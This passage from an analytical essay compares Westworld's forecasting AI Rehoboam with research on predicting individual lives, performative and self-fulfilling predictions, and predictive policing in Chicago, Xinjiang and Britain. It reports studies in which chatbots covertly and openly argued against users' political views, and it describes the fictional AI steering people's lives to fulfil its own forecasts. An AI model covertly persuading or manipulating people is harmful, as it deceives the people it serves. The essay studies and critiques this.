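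The interviews show where the irreducible error came from. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died, which happened after the last survey the models could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because that term he attended an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was young. The surveys had no questions about neighbours like that. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey had told an interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available.

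Incite would have known much of this, including the neighbour from phone calls and the quarrels with Hennessey's mother from messages. Rehoboam would also have recorded the death of Bella's father on the day it happened and could have revised her forecast. But a forecast made six years earlier could have allowed for his death only if Rehoboam had predicted that too. Data like Incite's should therefore improve forecasts for the next month much more than forecasts for the next decade.

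### Danish and Dutch registers

The low scores might have been due to the data, since a survey of a few thousand families every few years collects far less than Incite does. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued that more detailed records give different results. They used Danish government registers, which list jobs, pay, addresses and hospital visits by the day for a population of about six million.

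The life2vec model treats a life like a text. Each event becomes a short sentence in an artificial language, for example a month's pay for a certain job in a certain town. The model learns by filling in hidden words and checking whether events are in the right order. The researchers then trained it to predict which working-age adults would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, 11% better than the other methods they tried.

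The press preferred a different figure, an accuracy of 78%. One newspaper wrote that the model could predict a person's death with "eerily exact accuracy". Sune Lehmann, who led the work, told Communications of the ACM that he had spent a planned holiday correcting such stories. He had chosen to predict death to catch people's attention, and said he might have chosen income if he had known what would follow.

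The 78% applies to a balanced sample, in which about as many people died as survived. In the real population, very few people of that age die within four years. Suppose 1% do, and the model is right about 78% of people in each group. Among 100,000 people, it would pick out 780 of the 1,000 who die, but also 21,780 who survive. Only about 3.5% of the people on its list would die. Its accuracy would still be 78%, but anybody could reach 99% by predicting that everyone lives. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* also raises this problem. The list could help a doctor decide whom to examine, because the people on it have more than three times the average risk of dying, but it couldn't justify telling any of them that they will die. Suicide is even rarer, so a profile like Caleb's would need far greater accuracy.

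Savcisens and his colleagues also looked at five deaths among people the model had rated low risk. Two were accidents, two were cancers and one was a heart attack. In their paper, they forbid using life2vec for decisions about individuals. Lehmann told Scientific American that he was comfortable with the project partly because he trusts the Danish government, and that he would not have built such a model in the United States, which has no federal data privacy law.

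Dutch researchers have since tested more directly whether registers solve the problem. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey that included 1,382 people whose outcome was known, and others used government registers covering nearly six million people. The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect model scores 1.

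The best model scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the registers. With the registers, it identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 45% of those it predicted would have a child did not. Adapted versions of life2vec and of a large language model both scored 0.57, slightly less than an ordinary method based on decision trees.

The survey's great advantage was that interviewers had asked people whether they wanted a child. A model using only their answers scored 0.64. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the score somewhat, but the register model still did worse when the organisers tested both on the same people. Answers to this one question from about a thousand people were roughly as informative as the official histories of four million. Incite could probably tell from a couple's messages whether they wanted a child. If it predicted births better than the Dutch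 registers, those messages would be a more likely reason than the size of its files.

### Diseases, answers and choices

Forecasts of illness now reach further ahead than most others. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that adapts the design behind ChatGPT to sequences of diagnoses. It was trained on data from 400,000 people in Britain and tested, unchanged, on data from 1.9 million in Denmark. Delphi-2M estimates how often people with a given history will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases, about as accurately as models built for a single disease. It can also generate possible medical futures up to 20 years long. Each run gives a different future for the same person, and many runs together describe that person's risk. Delphi-2M might estimate that 80 in 1,000 people with a certain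 history will have a stroke, whereas a profile in *Westworld* would have to identify those 80 people.

*LifeSentence* (2026) comes closer to forecasting a whole life. It is a language model trained on surveys that follow the same people for years, and it predicts the next event in a person's life and the age at which it will happen. It gets both right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model, but it is less accurate between the ages of 20 and 30, when a lot changes at once. At the same overall rate, and assuming that its errors are independent, it would get three events in a row right only roughly 4% of the time, which gives an idea of how quickly a detailed forecast becomes unreliable.

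Researchers also use language models to stand in for particular people. One method is to give a general model the transcript of a long interview with someone and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that such models often fall back on stereotypes about the person's age, sex or background. They trained their own model, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Given someone's views on family and work, for example, it predicts whether that person thinks cheating on taxes can be justified. Its average accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour was 50.4%, against 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general models. An accuracy of 100% is not a realistic expectation, because people do not always give the same answer when asked twice.

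Chiron did better with groups, as Asimov would have expected. In experiments that were not in its training data, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect 90.5% of the time. That figure is not strictly comparable with the one for individuals, because an effect can go only two ways and a questionnaire may offer five or ten answers.

*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) is more hopeful about predicting individuals. It used essays that British people born in 1958 had written as children. Language models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education from these about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The study covered only one cohort, and schooling has changed since. But the essays, like the Dutch question about wanting a child, captured information in people's own words that official records leave out, so the calls and texts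 may be the items on Dolores's list that are most useful for prediction.

### Forecasting the news

AI has improved much faster at forecasting public events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that a bot came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. In September, bots took the top two places, AFP reported in October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI models about level with the most accurate human forecasters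 on that separate test in July 2026.

We can learn little about profiles from these results, because the contest questions are about events that newspapers cover, and they resolve within months. All the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, for instance, resolved between January and May. A forecaster can read hundreds of articles on an election and look up how similar elections went, but has no news coverage to consult about whether Caleb will keep his job.

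The contests also rank forecasters against each other, so bots that tie with the professionals are as good as the best people but may still be wrong often. The leading teams in the Fragile Families Challenge were close to each other too, and none of them could predict much. The bots' success is better evidence for Rehoboam's work on wars and markets, though Serac's warnings about human extinction concern a much more distant future than any of these contests.

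### How much of the error is chance

The Dutch results suggest that data on more people will not help much. Beyond about 100,000 people, the best register model hardly improved. Very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to be what Lundberg and his co-authors call irreducible, meaning that no model could remove it using the same records, though better records could reduce it. For example, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both.

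Some of the error would remain even with perfect records. Sivak and her co-authors estimated how much by simulating a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck decide who has a child. Luck affects whether a couple conceives in the first month or the thirtieth, whether a pregnancy fails, and whether contraception works. A model given everything except the luck would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, which left room for improvement. The researchers think the true limit is lower than their estimate, because nobody in their simulation changes their mind or separates.

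Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to claims of this kind. They reserve "irreducible" for pure chance, and argue that nobody can know how much of today's error is chance without first measuring everything else perfectly. They write that forecasting lives may one day be trivial. They are right that a low score with one set of data doesn't show how well all possible data would do, and no researcher has had access to a whole population's private messages and recorded conversations. Their argument doesn't rule out the season's premise, but it gives no reason to believe it. Yan and Rahal also accept that distance matters, since someone's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote two elections later. The Dutch simulation covered only three years and one kind of event. A profile that runs to a person's death has to stay accurate through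 decades of accidents, illnesses and chance meetings, including those that happen to other people.

The evidence so far favours the reviewers on individual lives, though more because of events like the death of Bella's father than because people are irrational. Serac could do a lot of harm with much weaker forecasts, even if Rehoboam did not act to make its own come true. An employer with a thousand applicants gains from a score that is only slightly better than guessing, because the errors average out over everyone it hires. Caleb has only one life and is turned down each time because of the same score, so its errors do not average out for him.

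## Caleb's profile: predictions that change what they predict

Rehoboam acts to make its forecasts come true, and the third episode shows how through Caleb. After breakfast at the diner, Dolores takes him to a pier and tells him that he will kill himself there. Elite Daily puts the predicted death ten years away, and SlashFilm ten to twelve. Doux Reviews (2020) traces the forecast to his childhood trauma, his time in the army and his history of depression. Caleb dismisses it at first, then has to acknowledge that he has suicidal thoughts.

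In the meantime, the forecast shuts Caleb out of well-paid work, lasting relationships and marriage. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, in *Deus Ex*, adds children. Dolores tells him that he might have had a chance before the system, but now he will only ever be a construction worker or a petty criminal. She says nobody will invest in a man who is going to kill himself, and "by not investing, they ensure the outcome".

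### How the forecast comes true

A forecast of Caleb's suicide could help bring it about without anyone wishing him harm. Suppose Rehoboam starts with a moderately raised risk, based on Caleb's history. Rehoboam had shaped some of that history itself, because Caleb had once been an outlier. Employers, or their screening software, then turn him down for any job that would require training him. He carries on with building work and small crimes, earns little and lives alone, all of which make suicide more likely. If he does die at the pier, Incite will record the forecast as a success, and the next man with a similar history will get a worse score.

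The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, for a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* uses a wider definition, which also covers predictions that would have come true anyway but now come true in a different way. This definition fits Caleb better, because no one can tell from Rehoboam's records whether he would have killed himself even with a good job. The records cover only the life in which employers turned him down.

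The loop is much stronger when all employers use the same forecast, as they do in Caleb's case. If ten employers each toss a coin to decide whether to reject an applicant, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in a thousand. If they all use the result of a single toss, the chance is one in two.

### A worthless score that looks accurate

A score can look accurate even if it contains no information. Suppose a scoring system flags 100 of 200 identical people at random, and employers refuse the flagged people and hire the rest. Suppose also that 40% of people without a job "fail" (for example, by going bankrupt or ending up in prison), compared with 10% of people with a job.

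| | Fail | Do not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 40 | 60 |
| Not flagged and hired | 10 | 90 |

The flagged people fail four times as often as the unflagged people, and the flags pick out 40 of the 50 failures. Statisticians often grade a score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. The random flags get 0.7, which would look respectable to a buyer.

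If employers had hired all 200, only 20 would have failed, so the flags caused 30 failures. The harm is smaller if there are only 100 jobs, because 50 people will fail no matter whom employers hire. But a new lottery each year would at least spread the bad luck around, whereas a flag stays with the same person.

An employer could discover that the score is wrong by hiring some flagged people anyway and finding that only 10% of them failed. Without such a test, its records will keep confirming the score. Real scores are rarely pure noise, and Caleb's depression does raise his risk. But some of the gap between flagged and unflagged people existed before the flag and some was caused by it, and the records don't separate the two.

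### The mathematics of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general mathematical form. Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and his co-authors replace D with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results once somebody puts that model to use. They define a model's "performative risk" as its average error on the data it brings about:

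PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the error the model makes on them. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the people. Developers often respond to changing data by retraining, and each new model changes the data again. If retraining eventually stops changing the model, that model is "performatively stable", meaning that no other model would do better on the data this one produces. A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest performative risk.

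The two can differ even in a simple case. In an example from the same paper, people come in two types, X = +1 and X = −1, and the model predicts success with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the difference that existed anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's own effect. If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25, then 60% of the first type and 40% of the second succeed before anyone uses a model. A model trained on those figures widens the gap to 62.5% and 37.5% as soon as it goes into use. Repeated retraining widens it further, until the rates settle at about 63.3% and 36.7%, where the forecasts match the actual rates.

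The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 70% and 30%, but the real figures under it are 65% and 35%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232), because its exaggerated predictions push the two types further apart, which makes each person's outcome less uncertain. The gain is tiny here, but if Serac judged a machine only by its accuracy, it would score better by making people more predictable.

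Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model close to the optimum if the error function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the population. Without such conditions, retraining can settle on the model with the highest possible performative risk, as in a case described by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

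An example in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) makes the reason clearer. The probability of an outcome is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 50% and slightly more will be right on average and pass every reasonable statistical check, but the forecasts will give no useful information. Their average squared error is 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% produces the outcome in 1% of cases and a forecast of 100% produces it in 99%, so either has an error of only 0.01.

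If the predicted outcome is failure in life, a forecast that ruins 99 people in 100 is exactly as accurate as one that ruins a single person. Somebody therefore has to decide which future to aim for, and Perdomo notes that developers can write the outcome they want directly into the model's objective. Serac does this openly, at least within Incite. An employer that buys a screening tool because it is accurate may be making the same sort of choice without realising it.

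### Accurate medical models that cause harm

Doctors base many decisions on forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

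To illustrate the paradox with invented numbers, suppose that 45 in 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with treatment and 30 in 100 without it, while 70 in 100 of the other patients survive either way. If the two groups are equally large, the model's AUC is 0.63 when everyone is treated. It rises to 0.70 once the hospital follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Fifteen more in every 100 of those patients die within six months, but a manager who checks only the model's performance will conclude that it has improved.

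van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated either everybody or nobody. In simulations with ordinary-sized treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. The reverse also occurs. A model that leads doctors to give high-risk patients a drug that saves them will look worse afterwards, because the patients it worried about have survived, and a careless hospital might withdraw it.

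They also looked at calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the predicted outcome. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it must be useless for choosing treatments, because it either changed no decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. The same reasoning would apply to a profile like Caleb's. If it was equally accurate before and after employers began to act on it, their decisions cannot have affected his life much, and Dolores would be wrong to blame them.

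Their preferred remedy is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes an easier approach, which is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts have influenced and to look for patients whom doctors treated despite a bad forecast. This works only while such patients exist. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial-lung treatment to anybody with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the treatment later improved, doctors who followed the rule would never find out that these patients could now benefit.

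### Evidence from shops, lenders and schools

The medical cases are realistic thought experiments. For work, there is good evidence that people's expectations of each other can be self-fulfilling. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers in French supermarkets who had almost no say in which manager they worked under. Cashiers from ethnic minorities were absent more often and scanned goods more slowly on days when they worked for a manager with a stronger bias against minorities. On days with unbiased managers, they did better than the other cashiers. The biased managers seem to have spent less time with them, which is quite close to Dolores's remark about investing.

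The evidence on credit is more mixed. American credit reports drop the record of a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on the type. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) used this difference to measure the effect of a bad mark. When the record disappeared, people's credit limits and borrowing went up a lot, so lenders had clearly been holding it against them. But their employment and earnings hardly changed, so Caleb's loop may be stronger than the real one.

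Wisconsin uses an early-warning system to predict which pupils will drop out, so that school staff can help them. Perdomo and three co-authors evaluated it in 2023 and found that it ranked pupils by risk accurately, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on how many graduated. The pupils at highest risk probably needed more than to be identified. Rehoboam could have flagged Caleb for help in the same way, since a forecast of suicide ten years ahead leaves time to prevent it.

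### Closing doors and changing minds

Controlling what Caleb is offered is different from persuasion, which people tend to fear most from present-day AI. Experiments give this fear a solid basis. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament over nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

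In such experiments, however, participants have agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to Rehoboam's secrecy. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

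The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by one percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunity. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page. But lack of opportunity can't explain the whole difference. If the entire covert effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a proper argument. The comparison also slightly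 overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test about social media, an effect of 0.17 had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the abilities AI shows in studies have led to persuasion outside the laboratory. This is reassuring about chatbots, but less so about Rehoboam. A chatbot discusses the economy only if the user brings it up, whereas a screening system affects every applicant, whether or not they are paying attention. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Caleb is turned down without being given any reasons, and he cannot change the result by disagreeing with it.

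### Dolores sends everyone their profile

In the fifth episode, a copy of Dolores in the body of Liam's security chief uses Liam's access to Rehoboam to send out all the profiles. People read them on their phones, and violence spreads around the world. Ash, one of Caleb's partners in crime, is so angry at what Rehoboam holds that she shoots Liam dead. As Nussbaum points out, Dolores later turns out to have paid for and directed some of the unrest. The riots are therefore weak evidence, even within the story, of how people react to reading their own future.

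Economists have argued for a century about whether a forecast can stay correct once it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in the 1920s that an economic forecast could not, because people would react to it and make it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani dealt with prices, and Simon with elections.

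In their argument, P is the published forecast and p is the result, so p = R(P), where R describes how people react. A correct public forecast is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*. For an election, both P and p lie between 0 and 100%. If the forecast is 0%, the result cannot be lower, and if it is 100%, the result cannot be higher. As long as R has no sudden jumps, the result must equal the forecast for at least one forecast in this range. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to many forecasts at once, which a world full of profiles would need.

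Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%, because some voters like an underdog. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 55% and the forecast will be wrong. To be right, the pollster has to publish 56.7%. Serac's profiles are like the 60% forecast. Rehoboam calculated them on the assumption that nobody would see them, and Dolores published them unaltered, so we should expect them to fail. Profiles meant for publication would have to account for how people react to reading them.

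Such a version might be hard to produce. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some writers think the assumption that there are no jumps rarely holds in society. It fails, for instance, whenever an employer rejects everybody above a certain risk score. Perdomo gets round the jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random between nearby forecasts. He shows that data and a practical algorithm are enough to find a suitable rule, but the same paper also shows that a correct forecast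 can be worthless.

Suppose a man reads his profile and does the opposite, marrying if it says he won't and staying single if it says he will. Any yes-or-no forecast he reads will be wrong. If his chance of marrying is always 100% minus the forecast, Rehoboam can publish 50% and be correct, but the man learns nothing from it and Serac can't use it to control him.

It is easier to publish a forecast that comes true when people act on what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster completely, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster's private one would have been wrong. Rioters are probably closer to trackers, since a crowd protects the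 people in it. If people had still believed Serac, he might have stopped the riots by announcing that the streets would be quiet by morning.

### What people do when they learn their risk

No one has tested the effect of giving people a forecast of their whole lives, but medical researchers have tested narrower predictions. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2019), Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues took DNA samples from volunteers and told them at random that they had either a risky or a protective gene. In one experiment with 116 people, the gene supposedly affected their capacity for exercise. Those told they had the risky version performed worse on a treadmill, and their breathing changed. Some of these effects were larger than those of the real gene. In the example of the 200 job applicants, the flags affected applicants only through employers,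 but this result suggests that reading one's own flag can also do some harm.

Longer-term changes are harder to find. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 18 studies and found that telling people their genetic risk had no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) studied adults with a parent who had Alzheimer's and found no significant increase in anxiety or depression in the year after they learned the result of a test for a gene that raises the risk.

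These volunteers had asked to take part, received counselling, and learned about one disease. Nobody told them that an employer had been using the result against them. That part of the profile seems most likely to start a riot, and the medical studies provide little evidence about it.

### Good news for the successful

Nussbaum objects that many people should have enjoyed reading their profiles. If Rehoboam holds back the people it considers bad risks, those who have done well in life ought to find mostly good news. She thinks the series leaves this out to avoid asking whether Rehoboam's system is any less fair than one in which success depends on skin colour or rich parents.

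This is a serious gap in the story. Among the 200 job applicants, the 100 without a flag would have good reason to defend the score, and a real release of profiles might well have set the winners against the losers instead of turning everybody against Incite. The series has a partial answer, which is that even a rich man may dislike reading about his own death or his colleagues' opinion of him. He might also be unsettled to learn how much of his success came from an unfair start, like that of the hired applicants, who were no better than the rest and failed less often only because they had jobs.

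The only successful person whose profile gets much attention is a doctor at an expensive mental hospital, and Rehoboam predicts that she will abuse prescription drugs and sleep with her patients. Nussbaum wonders how anyone with that forecast got into medical school. Perhaps Rehoboam calculated that the good she would do as a doctor outweighed the risk. But then it accepted a risk to other people in her case and refused to take a chance on Caleb, even though it predicted that he would mainly be a danger to himself.

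## The outliers: detaining people for what they might do

Rehoboam's plan can accommodate a doctor who will harm her patients because it already accounts for her behaviour, but it cannot accommodate outliers, whose behaviour the system cannot forecast. According to CBR, the fifth episode reveals that Serac locks up outliers, including his own brother Jean-Mi, in a facility he oversees. Others may end up in a war, where they have fewer chances to do something unexpected.

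In the seventh episode, Caleb learns from Solomon that he was one of the first patients at the site in Mexico. The staff there "recondition" outliers with drugs and augmented-reality goggles to make them predictable. According to The Ringer's *The Host Revolution on ‘Westworld’ Will Be Led by a Human*, this works on only 10% of them. The other 90%, including Serac's brother, Jean-Mi, are kept in cold storage. The recap raises the question of why Serac doesn't kill them, since the equipment looks very expensive. The series gives no clear answer, but he may hope to cure his brother one day.

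In Caleb's case, the staff also replaced part of his memory. He did fight in Crimea, but he wrongly remembers his friend Francis dying there after they captured an insurgent leader. In fact, both men came home and rounded up other outliers for Incite. The "insurgent" worked for a drug company, and they kidnapped him on Incite's orders. When he told Caleb the truth about the facility, Incite put a bounty on each of the friends, and Caleb shot Francis first. The jobs came through Rico, the crime app that Caleb still uses at the start of the season. Incite created it to control crime and to have outliers catch one another without needing to know who was paying them.

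### Changing the data to fit the forecast

Solomon explains that the outliers did not fit the projections, so the data had to change. An honest statistician would change the model instead. Serac freezes the people who don't fit, which is like deleting awkward cases from a dataset, a well-known way to make a bad model look good. Each outlier he freezes improves Rehoboam's record without improving its forecasts for everyone else.

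Calling people "outliers" also obscures a gap in his reasoning. The word means that the machine's forecasts fit a person badly, not that the person is dangerous. A poet who changes jobs every few months might be an outlier, while a bomber with regular habits might be easy to predict.

Some people would look like outliers even if nobody were unusual. If everyone defied one forecast in twenty purely by chance, a given person would have a one in 3.2 million chance of defying five in a row, and about 2,500 people in a world of eight billion would do it. Serac would find all of them and mistake them for a separate kind of human being.

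### A thousand dangerous people among eight billion

Serac could instead look for dangerous people directly. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning something terrible, and his test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. That would be far better than any real test of what people intend.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | about 8 million |
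| Not flagged | 10 | about 7.99 billion |

The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is 990 / (990 + 8,000,000), or about one in 8,000. To catch the 990 dangerous people, Serac would also have to lock up 8 million harmless people, roughly the population of New York City. For even half of his flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one in every eight million harmless people.

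Retesting the flagged people works well only when each test brings in new evidence, as a biopsy does after a mammogram. If a second test were just as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 980 dangerous people and 8,000 harmless ones would still be flagged, so about one in nine of them would be dangerous. A third such test would leave only about eight harmless people. But the mistakes are rarely independent. If the first test flags a man because of an error in his file, a second test that reads the same file will probably flag him too.

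Domestic violence has the same problem, even though its warning signs are much more specific. Police Professional's *Can we predict domestic homicide?* describes a study of people whom British police had already reported for abuse. Of those who had threatened a partner or relative, 99.84% did not kill or try to kill one in the next 12 months. Police had recorded jealous and controlling behaviour in 12,123 people, and all but about 16 of them (99.87%) did not go on to kill or seriously harm anyone. Combinations of warning signs did no better. Although 29% of the people who killed or did very serious harm had a history of jealousy and control, that history was nearly useless for picking them out.

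Experts convened by the British government's chief scientific adviser made a similar point about people fixated on violence. The Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026) cites an FBI study in which 25% of active shooters had been diagnosed with a mental illness, but warns against treating mental illness as a predictor because it is so widespread.

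### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police tried out a list of the 426 people whom a computer model rated as most at risk of gun violence, as victims or attackers. The model counted each person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests, either directly or through one other person. Commanders received the names with little guidance on how to use them. Officers visited some people on the list at home to warn them.

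In a 2016 evaluation, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They found no difference in how likely the two groups were to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

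Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. About 0.7% of the people listed were killed, more than 40 times the city's average rate, so the model had found people in real danger. But it missed more than 99% of the victims, and very few of the people it listed were killed.

The warning may have helped cause the violence against one man on the list. Officers visited Robert McDaniel in 2013, although he had no record of violence, and told him that he was likely to be involved in a shooting. As *The Verge* reported in 2021, his neighbours took the police attention as a sign that he was an informer, and he believes this is why gunmen later shot him twice. Anyone checking the list against records of shootings would have counted him as a correct prediction.

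The police replied that RAND had tested an early version. Later versions scored people from 0 to 500, using factors such as their age, their arrests, and the number of times they had been shot. Data the city released in 2017 covered nearly 400,000 people. The department stopped using the scores in November 2019, after its outside funding had run out. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable, said officers had not been properly trained to use them, and objected that they counted arrests that had never led to a conviction.

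Predictive policing continues elsewhere in the United States. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes the report and suggests that the aim is to seize money and property.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

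Police in Xinjiang, China, detained flagged people in numbers much closer to Serac's. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which is separate from the social credit system, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Most are Uyghurs or members of other largely Muslim minorities.

Human Rights Watch published a study of the officers' phone app in 2019, after a German security firm reverse-engineered its code. The app directed officers to people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones had gone offline, or who avoided using their own front door. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Much of the system seemed to run on simple "if A, then B" rules, so a government can evidently detain people for what they might do without being able to predict what they will do.

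In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a secret police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch later examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman was on the list because of four calls from a foreign number, which was her sister's. Only about a tenth of the entries gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detention.

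China describes the camps as vocational schools and said in December 2019 that everyone in them had graduated. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Researchers believe many former camp inmates are now serving long prison sentences. Much less is known about how the police use the platform today, because the best evidence comes from leaked files that are several years old.

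The camps also resemble Serac's facility in purpose. In both places, officials hold people who have committed no crime, try to change how they think, and decide for themselves when the treatment has worked.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

In 2021 the British prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether police data could help the probation service judge which of the people it supervises might commit serious violence. The public learned about the resulting study in April 2025 from Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Statewatch, a civil liberties charity, had used freedom of information requests to get documents on what officials then called the Homicide Prediction Project.

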